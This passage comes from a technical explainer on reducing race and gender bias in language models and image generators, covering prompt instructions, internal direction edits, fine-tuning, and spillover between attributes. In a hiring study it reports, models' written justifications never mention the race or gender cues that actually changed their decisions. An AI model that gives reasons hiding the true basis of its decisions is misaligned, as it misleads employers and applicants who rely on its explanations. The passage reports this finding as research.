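The false claims about musicians had far more effect, and reversed the pattern across jobs. With the "all" version, the model overcorrected even where the grammar allowed only one right answer. Its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 80.5% on sentences that happen to fit a stereotype, and rose from 91.5% to 95.4% on sentences that go against one. The researchers also tried irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive", which left the bias at about 29 points, so extra text alone did not cause the reversal.

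Examples had a gentler effect than claims. The researchers gave the model 100 solved examples that went against stereotypes, with more for the jobs where it was most biased. The average bias fell to 15.1 points, but the remaining bias still had a correlation of 0.91 with the original pattern.

None of these methods worked in all four models. The placeholder method, the most effective one on the smaller Llama, left correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the other three. The claim with "all" reversed the pattern in the larger Llama (−0.80) and in Mistral (−0.56), but hardly changed it in Falcon (0.87). Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to correction. This is hard to judge from four models, and the larger Llama, the best of them at reasoning, responded less to the placeholders than the smaller one did. All four are much less capable than current models,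 which may follow such instructions more closely. That would not necessarily help, since the image models that complied most were the ones that overshot.

### What a conditional instruction needs to know

A conditional instruction changes with the request. Park and colleagues compared a fixed fairness instruction with one that a language model wrote for each prompt. The model first identifies stereotypes the prompt is likely to trigger, then writes directions that vary only the attributes the user left open. For "a female data engineer", the directions keep the person female and vary her age, ethnicity and appearance.

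The score below averages the skew in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance for prompts that name only a job. It is 0 if every group has an equal share and 1 if all the pictures show the same group.

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Instruction written for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

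The fixed instruction did slightly more harm than good. The tailored one reduced the skew in both models, but most of it remained, and SANA's pictures matched their prompts slightly less closely as a result. A language model's prediction of likely stereotypes is evidently not enough to make a generator produce equal shares, which are not always the goal.

A better rule would keep whatever the user specified, then check the context, since a date, place or event may settle who should appear. Telling a language model to think step by step does not reliably produce this behaviour. When Wan and colleagues tried it with historical scenes, the model could correctly identify that only men had taken part and still include women in its plan for the image. DALL-E 3 then depicted 70% to 72% of genders correctly, about the same as with the diversity instruction alone. Adding facts looked up in Wikipedia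 brought this back to roughly the level of a plain prompt, between 77.5% and 79.3%. For race, looked-up facts also worked better than facts the language model generated without a lookup.

If neither the user nor the context specifies the person's gender, the rule requires the model's current share of women for that profession, *s*, and a target share, *t*. To raise the share from *s* to *t*, software should add "woman" to (*t* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*) of the prompts. To lower it, software should add "man" to (*s* − *t*) ÷ *s* of them.

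| Job and target | Women now | Words to add |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, equal shares | 5% | "woman" in 47.4% of prompts |
| Nurse, equal shares | 95% | "man" in 47.4% of prompts |
| Nurse, US workforce (87.3% women) | 95% | "man" in 8.1% of prompts |

These figures assume that the generator always draws the gender it is given. They also depend on the current share, which a single adjective can change, as the "corporate" and "beautiful" hospital portraits showed. A more reliable method is to choose a gender at random for each person whose gender the prompt doesn't specify, with the odds set to the target, and add it to the prompt. The result then doesn't depend on the generator's default share, as long as the generator follows the prompt. Ordinary software should make the random choice, because language models tend to keep picking the same gender for a given job.

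However, Park and colleagues found that prompts that named only one attribute produced more skew in the others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often came out as a White woman with blonde hair. Software that chooses a gender should therefore also choose a race, using a target for the two combined.

### Testing an instruction before use

1. Write a test set that includes male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed jobs, and jobs stereotypically linked with different racial groups. Add historical scenes, scenes with no people in them, and prompts that state a race or gender. Nurses and janitors are at least as informative as engineers, because a one-directional instruction does its damage there.

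2. Run each prompt without the instruction, with it, and with a harmless sentence of similar length. The harmless sentence shows how much the output changes just because the prompt is longer.

3. Ask for the group that the model originally favoured. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) pairs each of 34 neutral job prompts with one that names this group, because many corrected models can no longer draw it reliably. After a correction that balanced its doctors, for example, Stable Diffusion often struggled to produce a male doctor on request. The study used this test on changes to the model, but it works equally well for a hidden instruction that overrides the user.

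4. Generate at least 100 outputs per job and condition, in the way the product will generate them. If users receive one picture per request, test single pictures and not batches. Have people check the labels, and count refusals separately.

5. Compare each job with its own target, and list the jobs that moved away from it or went past it. An average across jobs would hide them. In the uniform-rule example, the average distance from an even split falls from 30 points to about 25, although two of the three jobs got worse.

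6. Repeat the test whenever the model, the system prompt or the wording changes. The same sentence turned Grok-2's chief executives from all men to all women and left most of its athletes male, so a result for one model or job is a poor guide to the next.

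## Correcting by changing the model

An instruction in a prompt does not change a model's associations. Anyone with access to the model's internal numbers can change the associations or limit their effect. Some methods remove or reset a direction, such as the gender direction, each time the model runs. Others permanently change the weights, the numbers learned in training. A third group steers an image generator towards a target distribution during generation, without changing the weights.

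These methods also serve different purposes. Removing an attribute stops the model from using it, which suits hiring, where the goal is identical treatment. Balancing is better suited to image generation because it makes the attribute appear in chosen proportions. An image generator with no gender information left in its representation of "nurse" must still produce a picture of someone, and it might produce a woman every time.

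### Zeroing a direction or moving it to the midpoint

As a language model reads, each of its layers holds a list of numbers **v** for every token. Let **u** be a gender direction with length 1. The projection **v** · **u** is a single number, the token's position along that direction. To remove the direction, subtract that part of the list:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u**) **u**

The position along the direction becomes zero, and everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this to word vectors in 2016.

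However, zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose text about women averages 6 on the direction and text about men averages 2. Zeroing moves everyone to 0, outside the usual range, and the later layers then have to work with values they rarely met in training. The affine version moves everyone to the midpoint instead, which here is *b* = (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

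The affine formula moves a woman at 6, a man at 2 and an unusual case at 7 all to 4. Both formulas erase the difference between the groups along the line, but the affine one keeps values within the model's usual range. Neither changes information off the line, where stereotyped words can remain clustered.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that zeroing race and gender directions left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, while affine edits to the same directions did not.

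### Hiring gaps that anti-bias prompts did not prevent

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed race and gender gaps in simple hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks checked whether this held under more realistic conditions. They took real résumés from information technology, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

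In the simple test, the gaps were small. The researchers then added the name of a real company, job locations and text about the company's culture from its careers page. This table gives the results for four open models when those details came from Meta, averaged over the four instructions. As before, a negative gap favours Black candidates or women.

| Model | Race gap, simple test | Race gap, company details | Race gap after correction | Gender gap, company details | Gender gap after correction |
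|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.6 | −6.8 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

Closed models had the same problem. When the prompt included Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 7 to 9 points. When the prompt asked for a brief justification before the answer, GPT-4o, Gemini and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gaps of 0 to 4 points. These rose to 5 to 8 points when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest average gaps were about 12 points, and the gap reached 15 points for some individual combinations of model, context and instruction.

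Whenever a substantial gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. One of the instructions forbade discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups, and another warned against replacing one bias with another. Given that warning, Mistral still favoured Black candidates by 13 points. Passages praising diversity on Meta's careers page might have explained the direction, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those passages. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

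More selective hiring probably matters because it puts more candidates near the cutoff, where a name can change the answer. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% when given the company details.

Reading the models' explanations did not expose the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in them. The researchers also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning at greater length, changed its decision when the demographic signals changed, and its reasoning never mentioned those signals. In one case, the same résumé from a military IT specialist earned "Tamika Williams" an interview because the skills were transferable. "Todd Baker" was rejected partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company, and an employer who read only one of these explanations would have found it reasonable.

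### What the internal correction achieved, and its cost

For the correction, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial prompts, taken from the study of Claude 2.0's decisions by Tamkin and colleagues. At each layer of a model, they

1. averaged the internal numbers for prompts about White people and for prompts about Black people, and did the same for men and women;
2. subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by its usual spread so that a few very large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1;
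3. found the midpoint between the two groups on that direction;
4. moved every token to the race and gender midpoints whenever the model ran.

In every test, this brought the average gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The directions came from artificial prompts but also worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that the correction isn't specific to the format of those prompts.

The correction also worked when the résumé contained no name. The researchers added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Two of the models favoured the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the correction, Mistral favoured Georgetown and Emory by about 1 point and Gemma 3 12B favoured them by 2.1 points. These gaps could be due to a slight overcorrection or chance.

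The 2.5-point figure is an average over the four anti-bias instructions, and individual results varied more. With one instruction, Gemma 3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points in favour of women. Each instruction was tested on only about 220 pairs, so if the two results differed in a tenth of them, the margin of error is about 4 points. An employer would use a single prompt and would need a larger test of it.

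The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, to measure how much general ability the models lost. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The correction also changed how many people got interviews. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. MMLU does not measure whether the corrected model still picks the best applicants. A developer would have to vary the applicants' qualifications as well to check that.

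The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so customers of a closed service cannot apply it. The experiments also covered only two races and two genders.

### Why removing gender does not balance pictures

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, tested debiasVL, an earlier method that uses a projection to remove gender from the numbers representing a prompt. They measured bias as the difference between the shares of men and women in the pictures, averaged over 50 occupations. The method increased bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.67 to 0.98, which is like going from an 84–16 split to a 99–1 split. With a shorter prompt and the same large set of training occupations, it reduced bias from 0.61 to 0.38. Removing the gender signal from the prompt evidently does not determine which gender the generator draws.

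Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, deal with this by putting some variation back. Their method first finds a projection that keeps as much of the prompt's meaning as possible while removing the average differences between groups. Used alone, this made faces too neutral. A male firefighter, for example, lost his beard. The method therefore adds noise along the direction it has just suppressed:

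new prompt numbers = projected numbers + *ε* × *δ* × **ν**

Here **ν** is the direction from the overall average to one group's average, *δ* is a random draw from the positions of that group's example prompts, and *ε* sets the strength. As the researchers raised the strength from −5 to 15, the firefighters went from mostly men to mostly women. The projection removes the attribute, and the noise produces much of the balance.

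Fu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3's gender fairness score across 100 occupations rose from 0.17 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 means only one gender and 1 means equal shares. The average split went from about 92–8 to 72–28. Naming a man in some prompts and a woman in others did better, at 0.73, or about 63–37. That split should have been almost even if the generator had followed the prompts and the labels had been correct. Some of the remaining imbalance may therefore be labelling error, especially as the labels came from DeepFace, which apparently misclassified many female nurses as men.

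Correcting race and gender together worked better when the method treated each combination, such as Asian women, as a separate group. In a smaller test, this gave a gender score of 0.43, compared with 0.11 when the researchers removed one attribute and then the other. The race scores were similar.

FairImagen also kept popes, kings of France and medieval blacksmiths mostly male, whereas naming a gender in each prompt added women. Fu and colleagues see this as respect for historical context, but the method does not look up history. It may have less effect on prompts strongly associated with men, in which case it would also leave the strongest modern stereotypes in place.

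### Fine-tuning towards chosen shares

Shen and colleagues built the target distribution into training. Suppose the target is half women, and the model draws 24 pictures of an engineer, 20 of them men. Training then goes as follows:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each face is female, and the software ranks the faces from most to least female.
2. The software considers what 24 random draws from the target would look like. They average 12 women but often give 10 or 14.
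3. For each such draw, it assigns "woman" to the faces that need the least change. A face gets a firm label only if it would get the same one in at least 80% of draws.
4. In this example, the top 10 faces get the label "woman". Four were already women, so the loss pushes the six least masculine men towards looking female. The bottom 10 stay men, and the four in the middle get no label.

The distribution loss is

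loss = −(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ ln(probability the classifier gives to the assigned label),

where the sum covers only the faces with firm labels and *N* is the number of pictures. Other penalties discourage changes to the rest of the picture and unrealistic faces. The software then adjusts the model to reduce the total. Tracing each adjustment back through every denoising step made the training signal explode, so the researchers used a simplified version that treats each step separately.

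They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Correcting race and gender together reduced the average gender bias from 0.67 to 0.16, and the race bias from 0.42 to 0.09. These are some of the results for gender:

| Occupation | Larger gender's share before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics repairer | 92% | 56% |
| Farm equipment technician | 98% | 55% |
| Cardiologist | 50% | 55% |

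The change for cardiologists is small enough to be chance, and it shows the loss leaving an already balanced occupation roughly alone.

The target shares can also be unequal. The researchers also asked for 25% older people, defined as about 40 and over, and got 24.8% on average. They applied this target within each combination of race and gender, since otherwise the model could have met it by making the White women young and the Black men old. The age target was useful because correcting only race and gender had reduced the share of older people from 20.2% to 14.7%.

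Each main correction took about 48 hours on eight A100s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Some of the corrections changed the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers. A much smaller change, training five artificial words to place before the prompt, reduced gender bias almost as much. The correction was weaker on prompts taken from real captions, where gender bias fell from 0.60 to 0.32.

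When researchers used a classifier to fine-tune the network that draws the picture, the network sometimes learned to make faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people saw as the other. Skin texture also got worse. The researchers recommend changing the text encoder instead. Anyone who uses a classifier this way should have people label the final pictures.

### Editing only the text side

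*LightFair* (2025) changes only the text encoder and needs no classifier during training. It uses CLIP, which represents text and pictures as vectors in the same space. In that space, "CEO" is closer to the average picture of a male chief executive than to that of a female one. Generated pictures are more skewed for occupations where this difference in distance is larger. The method fine-tunes the encoder until the two distances are equal. To preserve picture quality, the original encoder guides the first quarter of denoising, when the layout forms, and the corrected one takes over before details such as hair and facial features appear.

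In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender bias score fell from 0.73 to 0.30 and the race score from 0.54 to 0.18, with a quarter of the training load of earlier methods. The paper gives a mathematical argument that equal distances imply equal shares, but the remaining bias suggests that the argument's assumptions are only roughly true. Bias was harder to reduce in pictures of several people. In version 2.1, with three people per picture, the gender bias score fell only from 0.70 to 0.62.

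Developers can also edit a model's weights directly, without a long training run. Unified Concept Editing, from 2023, uses a list of occupations and attributes to calculate new weights for the layers that connect words to parts of the picture. It reduced gender bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.67 to 0.59 in the comparison by Shen and colleagues, but from 0.71 to 0.34 in a later comparison with different prompts.

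### Changing the person but not the house

A correction can balance the people in a set of pictures but introduce a stereotype elsewhere in them. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Stable Diffusion drew men from few racial backgrounds. Earlier correction methods added Black and Indian men but also made some of the houses look poor or run-down, which linked race with poverty.

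Their method, Entanglement-Free Attention, works in the cross-attention layers. In these layers, each patch of the picture gives every word of the prompt a score *S*, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The patch then takes in a mixture of the words' values *V*:

output = softmax(*S*) × *V*

The method randomly draws an attribute, such as "female", and adds its words to the mixture:

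output = softmax(*S* and *A*) × (*V* and *V*<sub>a</sub>)

*V*<sub>a</sub> holds the values of the added words, and *A* holds their scores. A small extra network predicts these scores separately for each patch. Suppose two prompt words score 2 and 1 in a patch. If the added word scores 2, it gets 42% of the weight, which is enough to change a face. If it scores −5, it gets less than 0.1%, so a patch of wall stays the same.

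To train the extra network, the researchers generated 2,000 pictures for each attribute and used software to outline the people. The network learns from two situations:

- When a noisy picture of a woman comes with the prompt "a female person", the added words should get no weight, because nothing needs to change.
- When the same picture comes with a prompt for a man, the network has to supply enough of "female" to recover the woman. A penalty discourages it from adding weight outside her outline.

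It therefore learns to intervene strongly when a prompt biases the output towards the other gender, and hardly at all otherwise. The outlines are needed only during training, and the rest of the generator stays unchanged.

Park, Lee and colleagues tested the method on 36 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 160 pictures of each. The imbalance scores below run from 0, when groups appear in equal shares, to 1, when only one group appears. The similarity score compares each picture with the one the original model generated from the same starting noise, and a score of 1 means the two are identical by that measure.

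| Method | Gender imbalance | Race imbalance | Similarity after gender correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | 0.60 | – |
| Fine-tuning with the distribution loss | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Interpret Diffusion (adds a fixed direction) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Concept Algebra, told which group to draw | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

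Entanglement-Free Attention's gender score of 0.06 is about what 160 fair coin tosses would give, so on average the method follows the random draw. Concept Algebra, an older projection method, also balanced gender almost perfectly when the researchers specified a man or a woman for each picture, but scored 0.59 when they didn't. The balance therefore seems to come mostly from choosing a group explicitly for each picture. The advance in Entanglement-Free Attention is that it preserves the rest of the scene. It also barely changed pictures without people.

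The correction failed for some professions, which the average doesn't show. The majority gender's share fell from 99% to 58% for nurses and from 94% to 51% for chief executives, but it rose from 58% to 71% for guards, a change too large to be chance. The scores don't show which gender was in the majority, so it is unclear whether the correction strengthened the original lean or reversed it. The gender labels came from CLIP, and uniforms or helmets may have caused labeling errors.

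The version that handles gender, race and age together made the generator 9.4% larger and added 0.29 seconds to the 3.69 seconds it took to generate a picture. Users can change the odds of the draw without retraining, so they can match the makeup of a workforce as easily as they can set an even split. However, the draw does not depend on context, so separate software would have to turn it off for "a male nurse" or for US Army nurses in 1944. The method also works poorly when the original picture has no clear face.

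### Steering without naming the attribute

All of these methods need someone to list the groups in advance. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, try to avoid this. Their method, SelfDebias, generates 2,000 pictures for a prompt and sorts them into clusters of similar pictures, then splits large clusters into smaller ones. When it later draws a batch, it estimates the share *P* of each cluster and adjusts the generator's internal numbers at each step to reduce

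Σ *P* × ln(*P* ÷ *U*),

where *U* is the target share. The target is equal for clusters at the same level and smaller for the subdivided ones. If two clusters have shares of 80% and 20% and the target is 50% each, this comes to 0.19. It reaches zero when the shares match the target.

This could reveal a skew nobody thought to look for, including in prompts with no people. But a cluster might reflect hairstyle, lighting or camera angle as easily as gender, and nobody chose equal shares of such clusters as a target. The formula also works on the average of a batch. Applied to a single picture, it would push the face towards a midpoint between the clusters, which is closer to removing gender than to balancing it.

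### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Target | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine reset | Internal numbers during use | Up to 3.7 points on MMLU | Removes the attribute | Changes overall acceptance rates |
| Fine-tuning with the distribution loss | Weights | About 48 hours on eight A100s | Any shares | Weaker on real captions, can fool the classifier |
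| LightFair | Text encoder's weights | A quarter of earlier methods' training load | Equal shares by default, adjustable | Weak on groups of people in version 2.1 |
| FairImagen | The numbers representing the prompt | Tuning the noise, slightly lower picture quality | Roughly equal shares | Leaves a sizeable imbalance, can change backgrounds |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | Ability to add a module | 9.4% more parameters, 0.29 seconds per picture | Any odds, without retraining | Guards, unclear faces |
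| SelfDebias | Internal numbers during use | 2,000 pictures per prompt | Equal shares of discovered clusters | Clusters may be irrelevant, needs batches |

The bias scores in these papers cannot be compared directly because they use different formulas, prompts and classifiers. The same fine-tuned model scored 0.23 for gender in its own paper and 0.48 in the comparison above. The image results also come from older versions of Stable Diffusion. SelfDebias depends on the U-Net, the network design in those versions, so it would need adapting for generators built differently.

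Before changing an image generator, a developer should first try the easier method of randomly choosing a gender and race and writing them into the prompt. This gave more balanced results than FairImagen, though Park, Lee and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Changing the model is worth the extra effort if the added words also alter clothes, houses or workplaces. The developer can check this by generating each scene with and without the added words, using the same starting noise. For hiring, the easier method is to delete names and pronouns, but the alumni-network test shows that other clues can still produce a gap.

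## Checking whether one correction has skewed another attribute

A correction that makes a model depict equal numbers of male and female engineers can also make the engineers it depicts whiter or younger. In fine-tuning experiments by Shen and colleagues, correcting race and gender made the people in the pictures younger. An evaluator who measures only the corrected attribute will miss such changes.

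### How adding women can change the racial mix

Suppose an image generator makes 60% of its male engineers White and 90% of its female engineers White. If women are 10% of the engineers, the White share of all engineers is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%. If a developer then raises the share of women to 50%, the White share rises to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%, even though the racial mix within each gender stays the same.

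If a correction moves the share of women from *s*₀ to *s*₁, then

change in White share = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (White share among women − White share among men).

In the example, this is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. An evaluator can estimate it before correcting anything, using one batch of pictures of women in the job and one of men.

Both batches have to show the same job. In the pictures that Gupta and Brown generated, the White share was 56.3% in historically male jobs and 62.0% in historically female ones. Most of that gap arose because DeepFace labelled more engineers, programmers and scientists as Asian. The gap is a difference between jobs, so if it were put into the formula, the result would be a predicted spillover that may not exist.

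Correcting race can change gender in the same way. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, asked the image generator SDXL Turbo for a tennis player, first with no race in the prompt and then with each of four:

| Race named in the prompt | Women |
|---|---|
| None | 50.9% |
| White | 56.3% |
| Black | 40.0% |
| East Asian | 35.3% |
| South Asian | 21.9% |

If software named each race in a quarter of the prompts, the share of women would fall from 50.9% to 38.4%. Judging by the percentages, each prompt probably produced about 320 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points. Chance therefore can't explain the figure for South Asian players. Luo and colleagues suspect that the training data contain few South Asian sportswomen, but they did not check.

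### When two directions are not at right angles

Spillover can also start inside a model, where removing the gender direction changes race scores if the two directions are not at right angles. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls such directions entangled and gives gender and professional position as an example.

Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same line. Zeroing the gender direction gives

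new race score = old race score − *c* × old gender score.

Suppose *c* is 0.6, a higher gender score means "more female" and a higher race score means "more White":

| Word | Gender score before | Race score before | Race score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | +5 | 2 | −1 |
| Engineer | −5 | 2 | 5 |

The two professions had the same race score before the gender correction moved them six points apart. But if "nurse" had started at 5 and "engineer" at −1, the same correction would have brought both to 2, removing a racial difference as well as the gender one.

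Removing the race direction afterwards does not solve the problem, because the two directions are not at right angles and the second removal brings back some gender association. In the example, it would move the gender score of "engineer" from 0 to −3. A developer can avoid this by removing the plane that contains both directions in one step.

*Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) compared correcting gender and racial bias one after the other with correcting them together, using word vectors trained on 56 million Reddit sentences. It scored racial bias by the average distance between words for racial groups and stereotyped words, so a higher score means less bias. Correcting race alone raised the score from 0.892 to 0.925. Correcting gender first and then race left it at 0.892, the same as with no correction. Correcting both together raised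 it to 0.924. FairImagen showed the same pattern in image generators.

Joint correction also has limits. When Cheng and colleagues added religion as a third attribute, the race score was 0.880, slightly worse than with no correction, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Balanced totals with missing groups

A set of 100 surgeons that is half women and half Black can contain any number of Black women from 0 to 50. If it contains *k* of them, it also has 50 − *k* White women, 50 − *k* Black men and *k* White men. The four groups are equal when *k* = 25, and the set has only White men and Black women when *k* = 50, as in the earlier example.

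With more categories, the shares of the combinations can vary more without changing the totals for each attribute. Two genders and FairFace's seven racial categories make 14 combinations. Even when an evaluator knows the total for each gender and each racial category, six of the 14 shares can vary freely.

A chi-square test can show whether race and gender are linked within a set of pictures. For each combination, the evaluator works out the count expected if there were no link, which is the total for that gender × the total for that race ÷ the number of pictures. Then

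χ² = Σ (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count.

The expected count for each group of surgeons is 25. With 50 White men and 50 Black women, χ² is 100, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. With 30 White men, 20 White women, 20 Black men and 30 Black women, χ² is 4. With a sample of 100, the test can therefore only just detect a split of 30 to 20.

Merging groups can also hide a loss. The worker profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected underrepresented both White and Black workers. An evaluator who counted only "White" and "non-White" workers would have concluded that every minority had gained, when only Hispanic and Asian workers had.

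Few papers on corrections report results for combinations of attributes, but *LightFair* does. It describes loading separately trained gender and race corrections into the same generator and scoring the pictures on six groups, such as Asian women and Black men. It reports that the two corrections worked together.

### Estimating spillover before making a correction

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, built a tool named BiasConnect that applies this kind of arithmetic to image generators. It estimates how correcting an attribute *x* would affect another attribute *y* for a particular prompt:

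1. Generate 48 pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a photo of a nurse", and 48 more from each version of the prompt that names a value of *x*. If *x* is gender, there are two versions, "male" and "female".
2. Have an image-reading model answer a multiple-choice question about *y* for each picture.
3. Measure how far the mix of *y* in the plain pictures is from the target. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting between groups that would turn one mix into the other. The researchers scaled it from 0, which is on target, to 1, which is completely biased.
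4. Pool the pictures from the versions in equal numbers. This imitates a perfect correction of *x*. Measure the distance for *y* again.
5. Calculate sensitivity = distance before − distance after.

Correcting *x* should move *y* closer to its target if the sensitivity is positive, and further away if it is negative. For two genders and a target of equal shares, the distance from the target is twice the gap between either gender's share and 50%, so a 70–30 split has a distance of 0.4.

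The researchers applied this to 26 occupations, five generators and eight attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, clothing, emotion and surroundings. For athletes, the effect of ethnicity on gender was −0.40, comparable to a shift from an even gender split to 70–30. South Asian athletes were mostly men, as were SDXL Turbo's South Asian tennis players.

Shukla and colleagues tested the estimates by correcting each attribute and measuring the others again. With ITI-GEN, an earlier method that learns a special prompt token for each group, the estimated and actual effects had an average correlation of 0.65, which is useful but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The correlation was 0.95 when they made the correction by naming groups in the prompt. The researchers call this unsurprising because the estimates came from almost the same prompts.

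The estimates are therefore most reliable for corrections that add words to the prompt. A developer who plans to change the model's weights should treat the estimates as a list of effects to look for.

The researchers also used ITI-GEN to correct each of the eight attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, for all 26 occupations. In 29.4% of the pairs of attributes, correcting one attribute moved the other further from an equal split.

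The 29.4% figure includes every negative score, however small. If the corrections had no side effects, chance would still make up to half of the scores negative, because two batches of pictures never match exactly. So the figure is not evidence that harmful spillover is common, and it doesn't show how large the harm was. A better comparison would be to generate two batches from the uncorrected model and count how many attributes seem to get worse between them.

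### Small samples, wrong labels and a different target

With 48 pictures from the plain prompt, chance can move a gender distance near an even split by about 0.28 in either direction. The athletes' score of −0.40 is outside that range, but many smaller scores would fall within it. The researchers found that discarding 8 of the 48 pictures changed the sensitivity scores by 10.5%, and discarding 32 changed them by 31.3%.

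Labelling errors matter more. When the researchers deliberately changed 5% of the image-reading model's answers, the scores changed by 10%, and when they changed 10% of the answers, the scores changed by 17.3%. The real error rate could be higher than 10% for some attributes. In an earlier study, the same model had an error rate of 18%, although Shukla and colleagues expect theirs to be lower because they asked multiple-choice questions.

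Age and race are usually harder for software to label than gender. Luo and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on 1,000 generated pictures that ten trained people had labelled. The models identified gender correctly 87% to 100% of the time, race 71% to 89% and age only 32% to 82%. After the researchers fine-tuned the best model on labelled faces, it reached 98.6% for race and 95.2% for age. An audit needs reliable age labels to check whether a gender correction has skewed the ages shown.

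Systematic labeling errors are worse than random ones. If the software tends to label nurses in masks as men, adding more pictures will not fix the error, and a correction that changes how often masks appear will look like a change in gender balance.

The choice of target can reverse a score. For computer programmers in the generator Kandinsky 2.2, the researchers measured how correcting clothing affected clothing itself. With equal shares of formal and informal dress as the target, the score was +0.88. When they instead took the target from 48 photographs of programmers found through Google Images, most of them informally dressed, the score was −0.79. Most programmers in Kandinsky's images were already dressed informally, so changing to an even split brought the images much closer to the first target but moved them far from the second.

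Race and gender scores can flip in the same way, so an evaluator has to choose the target for every attribute before the correction, including those the correction isn't meant to change.

### Choosing which attribute to correct first

Correcting one attribute sometimes improves another enough that the second needs no correction of its own. InterMit, from the same paper, uses the sensitivity scores to find these cases. The user chooses which attributes matter, a target for each, and weights that add up to 1. The remaining bias is the weighted average of the attributes' distances from their targets. InterMit corrects the attribute that should reduce this average the most, generates new pictures, and measures all the attributes again. It repeats these steps until the average falls below 0.35.

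In one example, a user gave equal weight to age and ethnicity. Naming different ethnic groups in the prompt also varied the ages, so age needed no separate correction.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the remaining bias averaged 0.33 with InterMit and 0.52 with ITI-GEN. The researchers selected an average of 3.15 attributes per prompt, and InterMit corrected an average of 2.38 of them. A person was visible in 99% of InterMit's pictures, compared with 92.8% of ITI-GEN's.

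This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the order well. InterMit corrected attributes by rewriting the prompt, so the two systems differed in how they made corrections as well as in which attributes they corrected. ITI-GEN was also used outside its intended range, since it is designed to handle at most three attributes and some prompts had five. A fairer test would compare InterMit with a system that rewrites the prompt for every selected attribute, without any planning.

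The weighted average can also hide an attribute that is still badly skewed. For lawyers, the selected attributes were emotion and gender. InterMit corrected only emotion and stopped with an average of 0.33. If emotion had reached its target exactly, the gender distance would have been 0.66, which is an 83–17 split. A user who cares about gender should set a separate limit for it.

### StereoSet and the "no free lunch" result

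For language models, the broadest test of spillover is by Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They took ten models with one to seven billion parameters and tried to correct gender, race, religion and profession stereotypes one at a time, using four methods:

- removing a bias direction at one layer near the end of the model;
- removing it at the last five layers;
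- adding an instruction not to stereotype;
- BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's weights.

That makes 160 experiments. After each one, they measured all four kinds of stereotype with a test called StereoSet.

Each StereoSet question has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, one continuation fits a stereotype (he speaks no English), one contradicts it (he is a teacher with a college education), and one is about dogs. The test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the three, and produces three scores:

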